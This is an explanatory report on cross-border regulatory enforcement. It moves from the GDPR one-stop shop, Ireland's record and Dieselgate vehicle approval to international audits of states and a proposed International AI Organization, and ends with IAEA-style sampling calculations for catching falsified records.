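A port can reinspect a ship that its flag state has neglected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in 2018, leaves other states much less room to step in, because one national regulator leads each cross-border case for all of them. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases involving many of the largest companies.

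### How the one-stop shop works

This arrangement is called the one-stop shop because a company deals with a single regulator instead of one in every member state. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the lead regulator is the one in the country of the company's main establishment. That is typically where the company has its central administration or makes its key decisions about personal data.

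Suppose a woman in Madrid complains about a social network with its European headquarters in Dublin.

1. The Spanish regulator forwards the complaint to the DPC and remains her point of contact.
2. The DPC investigates and writes a draft decision, including any fine.
3. The DPC sends the draft to the other regulators concerned, which can raise "relevant and reasoned" objections.
4. The DPC either revises the draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators vote.
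5. If the Board rules on the dispute, the DPC must follow that ruling in its final decision.

The Irish Times (2023) described a case in which regulators from nine countries objected to a 2021 draft decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The European Data Protection Board ordered the DPC to drop its original decision and adopt the Board's findings. Such a ruling normally needs a two-thirds majority, and by January 2023 the Board had issued one in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases.

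The Board can correct a lenient draft decision, but it usually has to wait for the lead regulator to write one, so delay by the Irish regulator can protect a company more than leniency would.

### Ireland's record

The figures below come from the DPC's annual report, except the fines collected, which come from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

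| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cross-border complaints with Ireland in the lead, since May 2018 | 1,927 |
| Of these, concluded by the end of 2025 | 1,519 (79%) |
| Of these, first lodged with another country's regulator | 67% |
| New complaints of this kind in 2025 | 315 |
| Cross-border complaints concluded in 2025 | 208 |
| Cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025 | 53 |
| Staff at the end of 2025 | 295 |
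| Budget for 2025 | €29.12 million |
| Fines imposed since May 2018 | €4.04 billion |
| Fines collected by January 2026 | About €20 million |

The DPC had 408 of these complaints open at the end of 2025. At that year's pace it would need about two years to clear them, even if no new ones arrived. Its 295 staff also handle domestic work, which is growing quickly. New cases of all kinds rose by 45 percent in 2025. The DPC noted that many people had used AI to write their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complex.

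Most cross-border complaints end in a settlement between the company and the person who complained. The DPC reported 163 such settlements to its European counterparts in 2025. A settlement may give the person what they wanted, such as the deletion of an old account, but it does not show whether the company treats thousands of other users the same way.

Large inquiries can take years. Meta notified the DPC of data breaches in September 2018, and the DPC fined it €251 million for them more than six years later, in December 2024, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025). This is a single example, not an average.

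Companies have paid only about 0.5 percent of the fines, mainly because of appeals. According to the Data Protection Commission's website, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the court rules. Delay makes a fine less of a deterrent even if the company eventually pays in full. For a company that earns 8 percent a year on its money, paying a €100 million fine in ten years is equivalent to paying about €46 million today, if no interest is added to the fine.

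### Is Ireland too lenient?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, has been the DPC's most persistent critic. ICCL's *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) claimed that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* noted that Spain's regulator had submitted 41 draft decisions by May 2021 with a smaller budget and fewer staff than Ireland's. The comparison is suggestive, but Spain's cases may have been simpler.

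Two years later, ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) reported that the Board had overruled Ireland and demanded tougher sanctions in 67 percent of its decisions in EU-level investigations. ICCL had first put the share at about three-quarters, but there were so few decisions that it fell to 67 percent when the Board reclassified one.

Shortly before that report appeared, Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, defended her record by pointing out that her office had concluded 17 large inquiries in 2022 and imposed more than €1 billion in fines. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, she said this was two-thirds of all the fines issued in Europe that year. Ireland has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and its total since 2018 is almost four times that of France, which comes second (RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's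 top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*). These totals contradict the charge that Ireland does nothing, but they are weaker evidence that it would have been strict on its own, since the Board had insisted on tougher sanctions in several of the cases.

The Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* says the Board sees this as a sign that national regulators are getting better at reaching consensus. Ireland's regulator may have learned which drafts the others would reject and started writing stricter ones, in which case the Board's power to overrule it has an effect even when unused. But the other regulators may also have grown tired of objecting, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the number of disputes.

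Lack of money does not seem to be the main cause of weak enforcement. ICCL itself reached that conclusion about Europe in 2023, by which time Ireland had the fifth-largest budget among the regulators. In the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026), Dixon calls the one-stop shop "at best a partial success" and blames the design of the law. She says the GDPR never laid down detailed procedures for cross-border cases, so the early ones produced disputes "at every single step". It also set no priorities, so regulators worked through complaints in order of arrival, including some from golf club members who wanted camera footage to settle arguments over scores.

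Ireland also has an economic reason to be lenient with companies that employ many people there. But slow procedures and long appeals could produce much the same enforcement record in a country that was trying hard to enforce the rules.

### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has responded with a procedural regulation that will apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, *Cross border processing complaints*, 2025). It covers only cross-border cases opened or lodged after that date (Matheson, *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*), so it will not speed up the inquiries already open in Dublin.

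The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) gives the lead regulator 15 months to submit a draft decision after it confirms that it should lead the case. In exceptionally complex cases, the regulator can extend this once, by up to 12 months. A draft could still take 27 months, and objections, a Board ruling and court appeals would add more time.

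Other regulators will also get a say much earlier. In all but the simplest cases, the lead regulator must send them a summary of the key issues within three months, and they have four weeks to comment. If the regulators cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Settling the scope early matters because overruling a draft decision at the end cannot supply missing evidence. For example, if Ireland's regulator investigated only whether a company had informed its users, the Board would struggle to rule on whether the company had used their data lawfully.

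A late decision remains valid, so companies cannot escape a fine by dragging out the case. The lead regulator is still under pressure to decide on time. If it extends the deadline and then misses it, another regulator that had warned of an urgent need to act can impose provisional measures in its own country. Courts must also consider missed deadlines when people sue a regulator for failing to handle their complaint.

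### Cars that recognised the test

Car approval in the EU had a different weakness, which was that manufacturers could shop for an approving authority, much as shipowners choose flags of convenience. A national authority must certify that a car model meets safety, environmental and production requirements before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer could apply in any member state, and the others had to accept the result.

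Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The emissions controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. An authority could follow the test procedure exactly and still approve such a car.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on American roads. US regulators investigated, and the scandal became public in September 2015. The researchers did not need to know about the software, because they could compare emissions on the road with the legal limit.

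The European Commission had already identified part of the problem in 2013. It judged the approval framework appropriate for its main goals but saw a need for rules on checking vehicles after approval, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). That regulation introduced such checks, and its rules have applied since September 2020.

Each member state must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five, according to a European Parliament summary. At least a fifth of the required tests must cover emissions. A country with 3 million new registrations must therefore run 75 tests, including 15 on emissions. One with 80,000 would need only two under the ratio, but the minimum raises this to five. A state can arrange for another state's authority to do its tests, so a small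 country does not need its own emissions laboratory.

The European Commission can test vehicles itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts* reports that the Commission also paid for extra staff and two new laboratories at its research centre. Without them, it could have made little use of its new power. The reform also tightened the rules on test centres to prevent conflicts of interest, according to EUbusiness' *After Dieselgate* (2018).

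National authorities still approve new car models, but the Commission no longer has to rely on their findings. The deadlines the EU is introducing for data protection cases would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its approvals were not late. A power to overrule the approving state would not have helped either if the other states had the same misleading test results. Only a new measurement, under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test, could show that the cars broke the rules. Retesting would do little to speed up Ireland's data protection cases, many of which depend on legal disputes.

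### Why Brussels supervises the models

For general-purpose AI models, the EU went further and gave enforcement to the Commission from the start. The stated reason, in Recital 162 of the AI Act, is to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Few people can examine a frontier model, and 27 national teams would have to compete for them. The teams would also duplicate each other's work, since a developer usually offers the same model in every member state.

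The GDPR's record is a further argument, although it is not in the recital. Under a one-stop shop for AI models, Ireland would probably have been the lead regulator for Google, Meta and Microsoft again. Herke Kranenborg of the Commission's legal service, speaking in a personal capacity at the same event as Dixon, agreed with a proposal to send the bigger data protection cases straight to the EU level.

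The case for central supervision is much weaker for most other AI systems. There are far more of them, and they include recruitment tools, medical software and machine controls. National authorities already supervise many of these products and the organisations that use them. They also know the local language and can visit a hospital or factory more easily than an official from Brussels.

Central supervision has drawbacks too. Under the GDPR, national regulators could build on guidance they had developed together under an older law. The AI Act had no such predecessor, and the Commission has to write the guidance itself. Kranenborg thinks the pressure to do this in time contributed to postponing parts of the Act. Central supervision also leaves every member state dependent on the Commission's small staff.

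Ireland keeps a role because AI developers also process personal data. In 2025 its Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train AI models. A developer with its European headquarters in Dublin may therefore have to answer to the European Commission for a model's safety and to the DPC for its training data.

### Could a developer move to a lenient state?

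A developer cannot escape the Commission by moving from one EU country to another, but it could try to leave a strict home state. Its legal seat is the easiest thing to move, and doing so may take little more than lawyers and paperwork. Dixon says that companies' legal status under the GDPR, including where they have their main establishment, has been in dispute "in almost every big case". To avoid such disputes over AI, governments could attach duties to the places where developers train and sell their models, as the EU already does for sales.

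Moving the actual work is much harder. Researchers would have to relocate with their families, and some would join a competitor instead. Investors may object to weaker courts or an unfamiliar legal system. A large training site also needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which can take years to connect. The most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so the United States could use export controls to deny them to a developer that moved to a country it distrusted.

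Developers can move their computing abroad more easily than their staff. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. In November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that were hard to obtain in China. Both companies kept their headquarters in China, and their reported motive was to get chips, not to avoid safety rules. But such arrangements mean that a home state can still have a developer's engineers and records within reach while the computers are in a country with few inspectors.

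Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The move is weak evidence about frontier developers because Manus built its product largely on other companies' models. The move also did not free the company from Chinese oversight. When Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry said it would review the deal under its export control rules.

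Threats and forecasts are easier to find than actual moves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up a market rather than relocating the company. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a stricter Californian AI bill could drive engineers out of the state, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's warning about rented data centres is also about what developers could do rather than anything they have done.

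Schwab and colleagues noted in mid-2026 that the United States and China remained dominant. This is consistent with the view that developers are hard to move, but does not prove it, because the researchers did not track relocations. Binding rules for frontier developers are also so recent that few companies have had time to move in response.

A developer's incentive to leave a state depends on how much the state's rules cost it. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and moving costs $150,000 for each, or $300 million in total. If reporting duties cost it $10 million a year, even a move to a state without them would take 30 years to pay for itself. But if a limit on training would cost it $1 billion in lost sales, moving would pay for itself immediately, provided the developer could still get chips and reach its customers. Governments therefore have little reason to fear that reporting duties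 will drive developers away, but a state that is alone in limiting training runs a much greater risk of losing them.

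## Who checks the states themselves?

A state that relies on another government to supervise a developer needs evidence that the supervision is real. International bodies already collect such evidence in three industries by auditing governments instead of companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how states oversee aviation safety. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates states' controls on money laundering, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how states carry out their shipping duties.

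| | ICAO | FATF | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | Aviation laws, staff, licensing, inspections and follow-up | Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the results they achieve | Work as a flag, port and coastal state |
| Who audits | ICAO staff and experts lent by states | Officials from other countries | Auditors nominated by member states |
| What becomes public | Each state's scores | The full report, with ratings | Anonymised findings; the full report only if the state agrees |
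| What can follow | Other states restrict the country's airlines | Grey or black list; banks become more cautious | No penalty from IMO itself |

### How ICAO scores a regulator

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* divides a state's oversight system into eight elements. Five cover setting the system up: a basic aviation law, detailed regulations, a functioning authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover using it: licensing, surveillance of licence holders, and resolving the safety problems inspectors find.

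Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition they used through 2024, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The score is simple:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a state and it satisfies 490, it scores 70 percent. Questions about aircraft design, for example, don't apply to a country that builds no aircraft. A question counts as unsatisfactory if ICAO cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, so the state bears the burden of proof.

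Every question has equal weight in the overall score, so a missing procedure for updating regulations lowers it as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating separate scores for the most safety-critical questions and for the three elements about using the system. It can also declare a "significant safety concern" about a state's oversight, though ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* warns that this does not necessarily indicate a particular deficiency at an airline.

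The average score reached 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. The agency's goal was for every state to reach 75 percent by 2024 and 85 percent by 2026.

### Better laws, less improvement in enforcement

States have found it easier to write aviation laws than to fix the problems their inspectors find. These are the average scores, in percent, for four of the eight elements:

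| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 28.5 | 35.7 | 70.5 |

West and Central African states now have aviation laws almost as good as Europe's by this measure, but score only half as well on resolving safety problems. Worldwide, average scores over the decade rose by 9.6 percentage points on the five elements for setting up the system and by 3.7 on the three for using it. Some of this lag may be temporary, since a regulator has to hire and train inspectors before they can start work. But the score for resolving problems rose by only 2 points, even though the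 score for qualified staff rose by almost 15.

Regional averages also hide large differences between neighbours. AFRAA's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026) gives Africa an average of 62.2 percent in 2025 and reports significant safety concerns in three states. South Africa scored 95.12 percent in a preliminary 2026 result, according to Business Day's *SA ranks eighth globally in world's safest aviation systems* (2026). FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026) gives an average of 66.6 percent for Asia and the Pacific.

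South Africa also shows that a state can enforce one set of rules well and another badly. In 2023 it scored 91.23 percent in its aviation audit, and FATF put it on the grey list for weak controls on money laundering. A good aviation record would therefore be weak evidence of whether a government can supervise AI developers.

High scores also need some caution. South Africa's latest score and Nigeria's rise from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026, reported in Logistafrica's *Nigeria*, both came from validation missions. On these missions, ICAO checks only whether a state has corrected faults found earlier, so it may miss new weaknesses in areas that were satisfactory before. Audits have produced more mixed results. Of 89 repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, 50 raised the score, by an average of 21 points, and 39 lowered it, by an average of 15.

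Many scores are also old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities in 2025, including validation missions, and seven postponements. At that pace, ICAO would need more than nine years to visit each of the 187 states it has audited. The official who runs the programme wants to explore time limits on old results. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six states, including Somalia and Yemen.

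It is hard to tell how much the audits have improved safety. ICAO reports far fewer fatal accidents since 1999, when the audits began, than it would expect from earlier accident rates, but it acknowledges that technology and other measures contributed. The audit scores may also understate differences in risk. Africa's average score is only about 7 points below the world average, but its accident rate in 2025 was 7.86 per million flights against 1.32 worldwide, according to BusinessDay's *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports*. A few accidents can change a regional rate sharply, and Africa's had been 12.13 the year before.

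### How a poor audit costs airlines routes

ICAO cannot ground anyone's aircraft. Other states give its standards force by restricting access to their markets.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments of foreign regulators. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that these assessments use the same eight elements. They test compliance with ICAO standards rather than American rules (AviTrader (2023)). This makes it harder for a foreign government to complain that Washington is imposing its own law. The FAA rates regulators Category 1 if they meet the standards and Category 2 if they don't, according to its *IASA Results Definitions*.

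Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States, but the usual consequence is milder. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US services but not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Mexico spent more than two years in Category 2 before regaining Category 1 in September 2023. The FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024) explains that airlines from a Category 1 country can add flights and sell seats jointly with American airlines without limit.

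The EU can go further by banning every airline certified by a regulator it does not trust. In June 2025 the European Commission added all airlines certified in Suriname and Tanzania to its list of banned airlines. Of the 169 airlines then on the list, 142 were there because of poor oversight in 17 states. A careful airline can thus lose its European routes because of its regulator, which gives it a reason to lobby at home for better oversight.

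These decisions have little effect on states whose airlines do not fly to the large markets. Since 2013 the FAA has removed a country from its list if its airlines have not flown to the United States or made joint sales with American airlines for four years and its regulator has had no significant contact with the FAA. Many states with the weakest oversight have few international airlines, so these decisions affect them least.

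### FATF and the grey list

FATF assessors rate each country separately on its compliance with 40 recommendations, mostly about having the right laws and institutions, and on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually investigate money laundering and confiscate criminals' profits. The assessors read documents, then visit the country and ask for cases and statistics. FATF's member governments discuss the report before publication and can challenge both the assessors and the country.

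A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it does not make enough progress, FATF can place it on the grey list, formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The country agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and leaves the list after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan. FATF puts the most serious cases, such as North Korea, on the black list and asks all countries to take protective measures against them.

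FATF does not ask banks to cut off grey-listed countries, but banks may still charge customers there more, ask them for more documents or drop those whose business isn't worth the effort. An IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The estimate is uncertain because FATF often lists countries during political or financial trouble, which also drives investors away.

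Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect in records of international bank payments. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two results are hard to compare because one measures the value of investment and the other measures the number of payments, but both suggest that listing has a real cost.

That pressure has changed laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. However, FATF's 2022 review found that although 52 percent of countries had the laws needed to identify who really owns a company, only 9 percent were applying them effectively. These figures describe countries in general, so they don't show how much the grey list itself achieved.

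*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested how firms that set up companies behave in practice. The researchers posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to such firms around the world, asking for a company with a hidden owner. Firms in tax havens were more likely to demand proper identification than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Havens had been under heavy international pressure for years, so this is some evidence that pressure can change behaviour as well as laws. It also suggests that powerful states can escape the pressure they put on others.

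### IMO's quieter audits

IMO's audits of member states became mandatory in 2016. Auditors check whether a state has turned the shipping conventions into national law and whether it supervises its ships, ports and recognised organisations. The state then writes a plan to correct any faults. IMO aims to audit each of its roughly 175 members every seven years.

Because IMO publishes mainly anonymised findings, a shipowner or insurer cannot easily compare two flag states. Trager and colleagues quote IMO's statement that non-compliance can have "serious and far reaching" economic consequences, but it comes from guidance on maritime security, not from evidence about these audits. The clearest consequence is for states that have had no audit, because their ships cannot qualify as low-risk in European ports. Port authorities there learn more from their own detention records than from the audits.

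### States that cannot afford an inspectorate

A small state may have too few aircraft to justify employing a full team of specialists. ICAO lets such states delegate work to a regional body that pools inspectors. Each state remains legally responsible, and still needs some staff of its own to read the inspectors' findings and act on them.

Pooling creates another body that somebody has to check. ICAO now offers to assess and score these regional organisations under a voluntary scheme, and charges fees to cover its costs. In October 2024, it completed the first assessment under the scheme's present form. That assessment was of the East African Community's agency and covered only general criteria and aircraft airworthiness. A body for African states and Madagascar is due for assessment by the end of 2026.

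Regional bodies and other states also lend experts. A West African organisation, BAGASOO, provided specialists to Nigeria before and during its successful validation mission, according to Okeke-Korieocha. After a 2016 audit in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. The African Civil Aviation Commission credits 36 assistance missions to 14 countries with raising the continent's average score from 56 to 62 percent (BusinessDay). Those missions probably helped, but the countries also had their own reasons to improve, and the commission has an interest in taking credit.

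FATF announced new criteria in October 2024 for choosing which countries to list. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion, twice the earlier threshold. It will not normally list the world's least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives those it does review up to two years to improve instead of one. This spares poor countries a penalty that could shrink the budget they need for enforcement, but criminals may learn which countries are unlikely to be listed.

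The nuclear safeguards system requires less checking of some states. A state with very little nuclear material, for instance less than a kilogram of plutonium and less than ten tonnes of natural uranium, can sign a small quantities protocol with the IAEA that suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection. About a hundred states have had one, which frees inspectors for countries with reactors and enrichment plants.

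The original version of the protocol suspended so many duties that the IAEA could not readily check whether a state still qualified. Since 2005 the IAEA has offered a revised version that requires an initial report on nuclear material and allows inspections. A state that plans to build a nuclear facility can no longer have a protocol. Even so, Saudi Arabia kept the old version while building its first research reactor, and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

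An AI agreement could similarly require states without frontier developers or large data centres only to file a short annual declaration and accept an occasional visit. The exemption would have to end while a large data centre is still under construction, since a developer could finish a training run within months of its opening.

### An International AI Organization

In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed combining such audits with trade restrictions in an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would carry out jurisdictional certification, leaving companies to national regulators, as follows:

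1. States agree on minimum standards for supervising frontier AI.
2. The IAIO checks whether each state has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them. It would probably also look at results, as FATF does.
3. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states.
4. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
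5. In the stronger version, a state must write both restrictions into its own law to become or stay certified.

The last condition is meant to solve a familiar problem with sanctions: each government would rather others bear the cost of imposing them. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, points out that under this rule, states would have to act together to avoid enforcement. A government that quietly kept buying from an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. Some evidence supports using trade this way. Trager and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties with trade-related enforcement were more likely to achieve their aims.

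Under one possible standard in the proposal, national regulators would license frontier models above a computing threshold, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. These requirements matter because an export ban on chips achieves little if a developer can rent the same chips remotely.

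If a state without its own experts asked the IAIO to monitor its firms, the state would still impose any penalties itself. This arrangement resembles aviation's pooled inspectorates, except that inspectors from one global body would apply the same standard everywhere.

### What would the auditors check against?

ICAO can ask 790 questions because states had already agreed on detailed technical standards. Governments have not agreed on such standards for AI. Trager and colleagues accept this and make the scheme conditional on consensus about minimum standards.

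Auditors could begin before governments agree on how dangerous a model may be. They could ask whether a regulator knows of every large training run in its territory, employs people who can repeat a developer's tests, and has ever made a company correct a fault. Experience in aviation and finance suggests that states would improve their laws first and their enforcement much later, so auditors should give the most weight to completed enforcement cases.

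Secrecy makes some standards harder to write. A good computing threshold, for example, depends on how efficient the latest training methods are, and developers guard that information. Trager and colleagues suggest that a leading state could recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it. They admit this would be less persuasive, and a rival government would have good reason to suspect the standard favours the leading state's own companies.

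### Would trade law allow it, and could customs enforce it?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security. Trager and colleagues think the IAIO's restrictions would probably be allowed if they followed an international standard and reduced risk effectively. A WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive one was reasonably available.

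The import ban looks vulnerable on the last two points. It covers any product made using uncertified AI anywhere in its supply chain, which could include a shirt designed with the help of a chatbot. A ban on the AI service itself would be milder and might achieve almost as much. Losing a WTO case might not matter much in practice, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 and a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing. But this would also leave a small state with little protection if a large one abused the ban.

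Enforcing the broad ban would be harder than defending it. A customs officer cannot tell from a shirt which model helped design it, and a company may not know which models its suppliers use. Forestry has a system for tracing certified wood through every owner, but software leaves no physical object to trace. States could more realistically apply the ban to online access, cloud contracts and government purchases.

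Chip exports are easier to observe, but the chips are not easier to track afterward. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on governments being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide either ability.

### Could states keep politics out of the ratings?

States would have reason to manipulate a certificate that determines who may buy chips. They might give allies lenient ratings or use audits to learn about a rival's developers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

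They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, alongside seats for other states. This might persuade the leading states to join, but it would also give them influence over their own ratings. Publishing the questions, evidence and scores would be a better safeguard, because outsiders could see whether auditors had treated two similar regulators differently.

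China may object to the whole design. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese institutions, calls for a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls as a zero-sum strategy. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Since the United States already restricts chip exports to China for strategic reasons, Beijing could easily see certification as a new justification for the same policy. The IAIO might address this concern by promising chips to any state it certifies, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for exports.

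### A state with only one developer

Certifying a state works best when its regulator supervises many firms. An auditor who reviews 20 of an aviation regulator's 200 airline inspections can learn how the regulator usually works without investigating any airline in depth. If a state has only one frontier developer, the regulator's entire record concerns that company. The auditor must then either read the company's file, which exposes the secrets certification was meant to protect, or judge the regulator mainly by its laws and staff.

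The regulator would also find it hard to stay independent. The country may have only one private company that could employ the regulator's experts, and the government may see that company as a national asset. For such states, direct monitoring by the IAIO seems better than certification alone. Trager and colleagues mention making this monitoring a condition of trade in some cases, though they warn that it would be controversial and could make ordinary certification less attractive.

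### When a powerful home state refuses

The hardest case for the scheme is if the United States or China rejects the audit. Passengers can tolerate an airline ban because other airlines usually fly the same route. But a market state that barred American and Chinese models would have to use weaker ones while its competitors could still use the stronger ones.

The penalty might also be too small. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and ten certified states provide 8 percent of that. If all ten bar its models, the developer loses $1.6 billion a year, which its government may accept to avoid foreign auditors. If the EU and other large markets joined, raising the share to 40 percent, the loss would be $8 billion and much harder to ignore. Trager and colleagues recognise that the scheme depends on a few key markets and that if one left, others could follow.

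Chip restrictions would not put much pressure on Washington either, since American companies design most of the advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures them and the Netherlands supplies essential machines, so in theory they could withhold exports. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its security, and neither is likely to try.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could start first. The group could not force a superpower to accept audits, but it could make certification a condition for hosting large data centres. A host state that wanted advanced chips and foreign customers would then have to show that it knew what was running in its data centres. This would work best if the United States supported it through its chip export rules, which it might do even while refusing an audit of its own regulators.

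## How much must be inspected to catch a violation?

Inspectors who gain access to a developer still have to decide how much to examine. A large developer may keep thousands of test logs and run thousands of computing jobs a year, far more than a small regulator can check. Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA have the same problem with containers of uranium, so they calculate how large a sample they need and check that many at random.

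### Ten falsified items among a thousand

Suppose a facility lists N items and has falsified D of them. If inspectors draw n items at random, their chance of missing any particular falsified item is 1 − n/N. Their chance of missing all D is roughly that number multiplied by itself D times:

chance of missing all ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

Let β be the highest chance of missing everything that the inspectors will accept. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives the number of items to check:

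n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Suppose ten of 1,000 items are falsified and inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing all ten (β = 0.05). The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so they need to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.741), or 259 items.

The formula slightly overstates how many items inspectors must check. They never draw the same item twice, so each sound item they draw makes the next one a little more likely to be falsified. Krieger and Burr showed in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

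The table applies the formula to other numbers of falsified items on a list of 1,000.

| Falsified items | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 50% chance | Chance of finding one with 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 500 | 5% |
| 2 | 777 | 293 | 10% |
| 5 | 451 | 130 | 23% |
| 10 | 259 | 67 | 40% |
| 50 | 59 | 14 | 92% |

A regulator that can check only 50 items on a list will probably catch a firm that falsified 50 items, but it has a 40 percent chance of catching one that falsified ten. To be 95 percent sure of catching a firm that falsified only one, it would have to check nearly the whole list.

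If the falsified share stays the same, the length of the list matters much less. Ten falsified items in 1,000 and 1,000 in 100,000 are both 1 percent, and inspectors need 259 checks for the first list and about 300 for the second. Sampling therefore helps most when lists are long and cheating is widespread.

### How does an inspector know D?

Inspectors don't know how many items a cheater has falsified, so they work backwards from the smallest violation that matters. A 1982 IAEA statistics manual starts with a "goal amount", the quantity of nuclear material whose removal inspectors must rarely miss. It assumes that a cheater would falsify as few items as possible and empty each one, so the number of falsified items, D, is the goal amount divided by the average amount in an item. If the goal amount is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and each cylinder holds 60, the cheater needs two cylinders.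 On a list of 500 cylinders, inspectors would have to check 389 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two.

Under the manual's rule, finding a single falsified item counts as detection. This keeps the sample small, but the rule doesn't specify what inspectors do next. They might check every other item in the group, give the facility time to correct its records, or estimate how much material could be missing.

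Inspectors must also recognise a falsified item when they draw it. If they recognise only half of the falsified items they examine, those 259 checks give them a 75 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent. A cheater can exploit this by taking a little from many items, so that each discrepancy is too small to notice. To counter this, the IAEA manual sets out several levels of checking. Inspectors might tip containers to see whether each weighs about what it should, then measure fewer containers precisely. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, extends the same sampling formula to a series of more sensitive measurements on smaller samples.

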